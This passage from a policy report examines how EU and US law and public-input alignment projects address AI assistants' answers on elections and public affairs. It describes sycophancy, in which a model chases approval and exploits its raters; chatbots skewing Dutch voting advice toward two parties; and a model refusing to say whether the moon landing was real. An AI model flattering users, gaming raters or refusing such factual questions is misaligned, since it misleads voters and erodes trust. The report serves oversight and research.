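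The Commission's record with search engines suggests that enforcement will be slow. In March 2024 it asked Google Search and Bing how they were handling the risks of generative AI, including false answers that could mislead voters. It sent Microsoft a further request in May. More than two years later, its list of formal DSA proceedings includes neither search engine. The Commission has gone further with X, opening an investigation in January 2026 that covers Grok and the platform's recommendations.

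Digital rights groups hope for different things. Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights told The Insider (*OpenAI способна настроить ChatGPT в соответствии с требованиями ЕС*) that OpenAI might have to control the quality of ChatGPT's output better, and that if it can't, people should ask whether companies should sell chatbots as search engines at all. Christoph Schmon of the Electronic Frontier Foundation expected users to benefit from more transparency, but warned that badly chosen corrections could harm their freedom of expression and information. Article 34 lists harm to freedom of expression as a systemic risk, so OpenAI can't comply simply by refusing every political question.

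### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act applies to the model underneath an assistant, whether or not the assistant searches the web. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can request documents, evaluate a model, order changes and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In extreme cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

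Developers must keep technical documentation that covers their training methods and what they designed the model to optimise for, which should include any reward based on user ratings. The Commission can request this documentation, but the Act doesn't require developers to publish it.

The Act places further duties on developers of the most capable models, which it presumes could cause harm on a large scale. These developers must test their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is the closest to civic information. It could cover a model that learned to deceive large numbers of voters, but is unlikely to cover one that misstates Arizona's rule on ballot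 signatures.

The Act also has a high-risk category for systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. A general assistant is not sold for that purpose, even if people use it that way. The duties for this category also don't apply yet. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* describes the AI Act and the DSA as parallel sets of duties that don't correspond exactly. Neither law sets a maximum error rate for civic answers.

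### The Dutch test of voting advice

Eight days before the Dutch election of October 29, 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority tested what assistants told voters. It compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok with two party-matching questionnaires, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, then checked which party each chatbot ranked first.

Four chatbots chose either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56 percent of cases, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). One of the chatbots did so in more than 80 percent of cases. If the regulator tested all four equally often, the other three averaged about 48 percent, so the skew didn't come from a single product. The regulator found that the same two parties kept winning whatever the user asked.

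The Dutch text in Security Management's *AP waarschuwt* shows that the liberal party D66 and the conservative-liberal VVD came first much less often, and the Christian democratic CDA almost never did. But Dutch voters gave D66 26 of the 150 seats and the CDA 18, while PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA together won 46, or 31 percent. The comparison is loose because the regulator's test cases were not a sample of the electorate, but it is hard to think of a fair method that would almost never recommend a party with 18 seats.

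The authority didn't think anyone had built the bias in deliberately. It called the failings "a consequence of the way AI chatbots operate", as quoted in TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*. One plausible explanation is that a chatbot places the user on the left or the right and then names the best-known party on that side, so it would rarely name centrist parties. The test can't show whether training on user ratings contributed, because it examined only the chatbots' answers.

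The questionnaires StemWijzer and Kieskompas use different statements and can recommend different parties to the same person, so a chatbot that disagrees with one of them isn't necessarily wrong. The chatbots' concentration on two parties is stronger evidence of a problem, because no choice of questionnaire would explain why a user's views made so little difference to the advice.

The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice, because nobody can see or verify how the chatbots produce it. The warning is most relevant to young people. In a survey reported in the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), 17.2 percent of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to use AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9 percent of those aged 55 and older.

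The authority could do little more than issue a warning. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets it fine companies and order them to change how they handle personal data. A voter's political opinions are specially protected data, so it could investigate whether an assistant stores them lawfully or uses them in training. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, which might help a candidate if a chatbot repeats a false accusation about them. But the CDA's absence from a list of recommendations isn't personal data, and the GDPR doesn't require an assistant to treat parties equally. Even on privacy, the Irish regulator usually takes the lead for companies based in Ireland, as OpenAI's European business is.

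### Flattery as a consumer protection problem

In a letter dated December 9, 2025, state and territorial attorneys general warned 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) counts 42 signatories. According to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), the letter defines sycophantic output as that of a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval, including by tailoring its responses to exploit the people who evaluate it. This definition is close to the problem of tuning assistants on user engagement and ratings.

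The attorneys general argued that such outputs may be "dark patterns", meaning designs that steer people against their own interests. They cited existing state laws that require companies to warn of risks and bar them from marketing defective products. They also wanted companies to monitor their models after release as well as during design. Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs* describes the letter as a threat of civil and even criminal action.

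The harms in the letter were suicides, hospitalisations for psychosis, violence and inappropriate conversations with children, and none involved elections. A state could try to apply the same theory to an assistant that endorses whatever a voter believes about a tax bill. But it would have to show that the company had deceived or harmed consumers, and being told that one is right about taxes is a much less serious injury. A case based on false advertising would be easier to make. If a company promoted its assistant as reliable on voting rules when its own tests showed otherwise, an attorney general could challenge the promotion without regulating the assistant's answers.

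The companies had until January 16, 2026, to respond, according to The Verge. It is not publicly known whether any company promised to change how it trains on user approval. OpenAI had begun training its models against sycophancy months before the letter, so later improvements in its models wouldn't by themselves show that the letter worked.

The FTC has similar powers at the federal level. In September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios described the subject as AI safety. Nothing public so far suggests the investigation covers the accuracy or balance of answers about elections and news.

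### Ordinary mistakes and free speech

No public body in the United States has general authority to order a private developer to correct an assistant's inaccurate answers about public life. The Pennsylvania election office can publish the correct deadline and ask Google to use it. Federal agencies can reject a model for their own use, and consumer protection officials can act against deception, but an unintentional mistake in a free answer doesn't clearly fall under either power. In the EU, the Commission can act on a pattern of errors that amounts to a systemic risk, but it has no general power to correct an individual answer just because it is wrong.

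A US legislature trying to create such an authority would face First Amendment limits. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and most of the justices rejected the idea that false statements lose protection merely because they are false. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the majority wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. That case concerned how social media companies arrange other people's posts, but a law requiring assistants to treat both parties evenly would probably face the same objection.

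Courts haven't settled whether an assistant's answers are speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected. Even if a model has no right to speak, its developer could argue that choosing how it answers is an editorial decision, and users could claim a right to receive the information.

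The government has more freedom as a buyer because it can decide what its own staff use. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't make public funding conditional on groups adopting its views outside the programme it was paying for. A contract that dictated how a company's public chatbot discusses race might fail for that reason. Informal pressure would be harder to challenge in court because there might be no written condition.

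US law gives public bodies the most room to regulate information about voting procedures. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that a state may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. When an assistant gives a wrong deadline by mistake, presumably neither it nor its developer intends to mislead. That might change if the developer knew that the assistant kept giving the wrong deadline and didn't correct it, although knowing about an error is not the same as intending to mislead.

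A legislature could instead require developers to test their assistants against official election rules and publish the error rates. This would not dictate what the assistants say, and the facts would be easy to check. It would still carry some legal risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court objected to forcing companies to state opinions on controversial subjects. The share of registration deadlines that an assistant gets wrong is a measurement rather than an opinion, so a rule limited to such figures would probably stand a better chance in court than one that required developers to report how politically balanced their assistants are.

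## Public input into model behaviour and training data

Some developers have asked the public how AI assistants should behave, though voters have no legal right to decide how an assistant answers them. Anthropic had Americans vote on rules for a model. OpenAI compared people's preferences with the rules it had already written, and Meta paid people in five countries to choose among deliberately varied answers.

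### Voting on rules for a Claude model

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that promotes public participation in technology decisions, asked 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot (Huang, Liao et al., *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). A survey company recruited a sample representative of US adults by age, gender, income and geography, but could not make it representative by race. The researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without that filter had data problems.

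Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. Each person had to vote on about 30 statements before adding their own. Together they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275.

One statement they removed was "The AI should be up to date with all current events." They reasoned that a written rule can't give a model newer information. That was fair for a model without web search, but a similar rule today could lead an assistant to look up this year's ballot deadline before answering.

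Polis sorted participants by their votes into two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it:

consensus score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

"Collective Constitutional AI" kept the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own rules. This put the cut-off score at 0.723.

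A statement needed more than majority support to pass, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, describes the process as a kind of majority rule. If everyone in the larger group and 60 percent of the smaller one supported a statement, about 86 percent of all participants would be in favour, but the statement would score 0.60 and fail. But the formula protects only minorities that vote as a group. If 14 percent of each group objected to a statement, it would score 0.74 and pass.

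The scores are also imprecise. The 275 statements received an average of at most 139 votes each, and the smaller group would have cast about 50 of those. With 50 votes, an estimate of 80 percent agreement has a margin of error of about 11 points, so chance probably determined whether some statements near the cut-off passed.

Huang and colleagues reworded the statements as instructions for training, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a language model uses instructions like these to choose between two answers, and the developer uses its choices as preference data. The researchers trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, including the human ratings of helpfulness.

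About half of the ideas in the two sets of rules overlapped. The public's rules emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more. The two models scored about the same on language and maths tests, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The raters judged the standard model slightly more harmless, equivalent to winning about 53 percent of comparisons. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

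The models also differed on questions closer to public affairs. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. On survey questions about political opinions, the public's model more often declined to take a side. Many people would want an assistant to state facts firmly but avoid taking sides on matters of opinion. However, the researchers wrote several questions to bring out differences between the models, including the one about the moon landing, and they did not test either model on voting rules.

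Both models were built for research, and Anthropic did not have to change its products to follow the vote. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities.

### Ranking answers against OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Roughly a third lived in the United States, so the other countries averaged fewer than 40 participants each. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

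Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and ranked four answers to each. One answer came from GPT-4o, and OpenAI generated the other three to cover a range of realistic opinions about how best to respond. OpenAI did not ask participants to read its rules, the Model Spec.

A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty. Disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

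The 80 percent agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds. If OpenAI counted agreement by pairs of answers, random rankings would agree half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect those learned preferences rather than what the Spec requires.

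OpenAI used a researcher and an automated system to turn the disagreements into proposed rule changes, then reviewed the proposals internally. It did not ask participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. An accepted change would affect ChatGPT indirectly, because OpenAI uses the Spec as a shared framework for training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

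One accepted change concerned the rule on political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the old and new wording. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content", and the new one allows political content about any politician, party or campaign if it is written for a broad or unspecified audience. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or demographic group to manipulate them.

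OpenAI turned down two other proposals, at least for now. Many participants wanted the model to write more tailored political content, but OpenAI considered the risk of large-scale individual targeting too great. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of the accepted and refused changes.

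The refusal on political targeting was probably right. A participant who sees one letter tailored to one voter might reasonably find it helpful, but has no reason to think about a campaign sending a million of them, each playing on a different fear. The refusal is consistent with OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions*, which prohibits individualised or segmented campaign messages even if a person reviews them before they go out.

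But the refusal also shows that the participants were only advising. OpenAI decided which proposals to accept, and said it would be less willing to change the rules that rank highest in the Spec. It announced the accepted changes before adding them to the Spec, so the study doesn't show whether the changes altered any of ChatGPT's answers.

### Choosing among deliberately different answers

Meta collected people's choices between answers, instead of votes on rules, for its Community Alignment dataset. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. A data-labelling platform recruited them and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on education and country. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. About two-thirds of the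 comparisons are in languages other than English.

At each turn of a conversation, an annotator chose the best of four answers. Annotators wrote some of the opening prompts, and others were set in advance so that different people would judge the same answers. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers see how opinions divide. In 44 percent of comparisons, annotators also explained their choice.

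Meta varied the answers because language models' ordinary answers are too similar. In a separate study, the polling company YouGov surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the same five countries. Participants chose between answers that reflected traditional or secular values, and between answers that stressed security or self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers matched only 41 percent of people's preferences, because nearly all the models favoured secular values and self-expression.

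Suppose an assistant gives four answers to a question about whether shops should open on Sundays, and all four appeal to consumer choice. A person who values a shared day of rest can only pick the answer she dislikes least. A model trained on her pick would learn which consumer-choice argument she prefers, but not that she values a shared day of rest.

Zhang and colleagues found that a model's answers reflected a wider range of values when it was asked to write four at once and instructed to "represent diverse values". At least one of the four reflected traditional values 60 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a set of four ordinary answers. For answers stressing security, the share rose from 30 to 53 percent. In Community Alignment, the opening turn combined three answers produced this way with one ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model.

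The researchers also tested whether the varied answers made values easier to learn. They trained models towards a particular value, such as tradition, using prompts from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots. Models trained on ordinary answers reflected the value better than the original model in only about half of comparisons, while those trained on varied answers did so in roughly 70 to 90 percent. This shows that models can learn a value from varied answers, but not that people would like the models better, because GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers for training and judged the results.

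The annotators didn't set any rules. Meta published their choices for anyone to use, without committing itself to train its own assistant on them.

### Judging as a member of the public

A thumbs-up records how a user felt about one reply to their own question, whereas participants in Anthropic's experiment voted on how a chatbot should treat everyone. OpenAI's participants and Meta's annotators were more like ordinary users because they said which answers they preferred, and the annotators had written some of the prompts. But both groups compared a range of answers and often judged conversations that weren't about them, much like the readers who rated answers for political slant.

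Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this difference in role may affect what people reward, which could help explain Community Alignment's small agreement gap. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement was about twice as strong in high-stakes conversations as in low-stakes ones. In Community Alignment, it was close to zero in both.

Voting on rules also partly avoids the problem that some users can't check an assistant's answers. Someone who doesn't know her ballot deadline can still decide that an assistant should link to the election office or flag uncertain answers. The public's rules for Anthropic's model included one against giving information without high confidence that it is valid. Such a rule could discourage guessing if the model that applies it in training can distinguish guesses from facts, but that model may also lack the correct deadline.

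### What a vote can't settle

Public votes are a poor way to decide facts. Suppose participants voted on the statement "The AI should say that the 2020 election was not stolen." If 95 percent of one group and 35 percent of the other agreed, the statement would score 0.33 on Anthropic's measure and be left out. A rule about giving all sides could then encourage the model to hedge, though the omission wouldn't make it claim that the election was stolen. A simple majority vote wouldn't be safer, since in some countries most people could be wrong about a disputed election.

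People can more sensibly vote on how an assistant should handle evidence, for example whether it should state a well-supported conclusion that many users reject. The rules they choose can still conflict. Huang and colleagues did not ask participants to choose between conflicting principles, which left the balance between "objective" and "friendly" to the model.

None of the three projects gave participants a right to a response. OpenAI published some of its reasons for refusing changes, which users who press thumbs-down cannot expect. But a participant who thought OpenAI had misread her explanation had no formal way to appeal and, unlike the European Commission, no power to demand reasons.

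### Criteria and tests written by the public

OpenAI's *CoVal* dataset (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) records people's reasons in a more usable form. It pairs contested prompts with crowd-sourced scoring criteria, so that others can inspect why people preferred an answer. Scores based on these criteria predicted human rankings held out for testing and revealed differences in behaviour among GPT-5 models. If people marked down an answer about a tax proposal, criteria like these could show whether they objected to its tone or to a missing argument. But the dataset covers contested questions, so it would be of little help with factual ones, such as those about registration deadlines.

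The Collective Intelligence Project has gone further and lets communities write the tests themselves on its website, Weval. Its *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* argues that a few experts can't write evaluations for every use of AI, and that people around the world already know a great deal about where AI systems succeed and fail.

In one Weval project, the Collective Intelligence Project worked with Factum and grassroots groups to test models on practical civic questions before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt included local context. Another project, closer to public services, tested answers about reproductive and maternal health in India. No citizen-written evaluation of elections or public services from 2026 seems to have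 been published, even though the US midterms would have been an obvious subject.

Such a test could draw on knowledge that ordinary raters lack. A poll worker in Utah could write the question "How do I vote by mail?" and require the answer to mention the four ID digits, which assistants often omitted in the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues. A developer could run the test before every release, but someone in Utah would have to update it whenever the rules changed.

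Anyone with the time and interest can also write local tests, which could favour well-organised groups. A party activist could write criteria that reward one side's account of a voter ID law, and a developer that used them would train its model on a partisan view. The election office could check criteria about procedures against the law. For policy questions, people from opposing parties could be asked to approve the criteria, which would be a reasonable safeguard, although they might approve only the questions on which they already agree.
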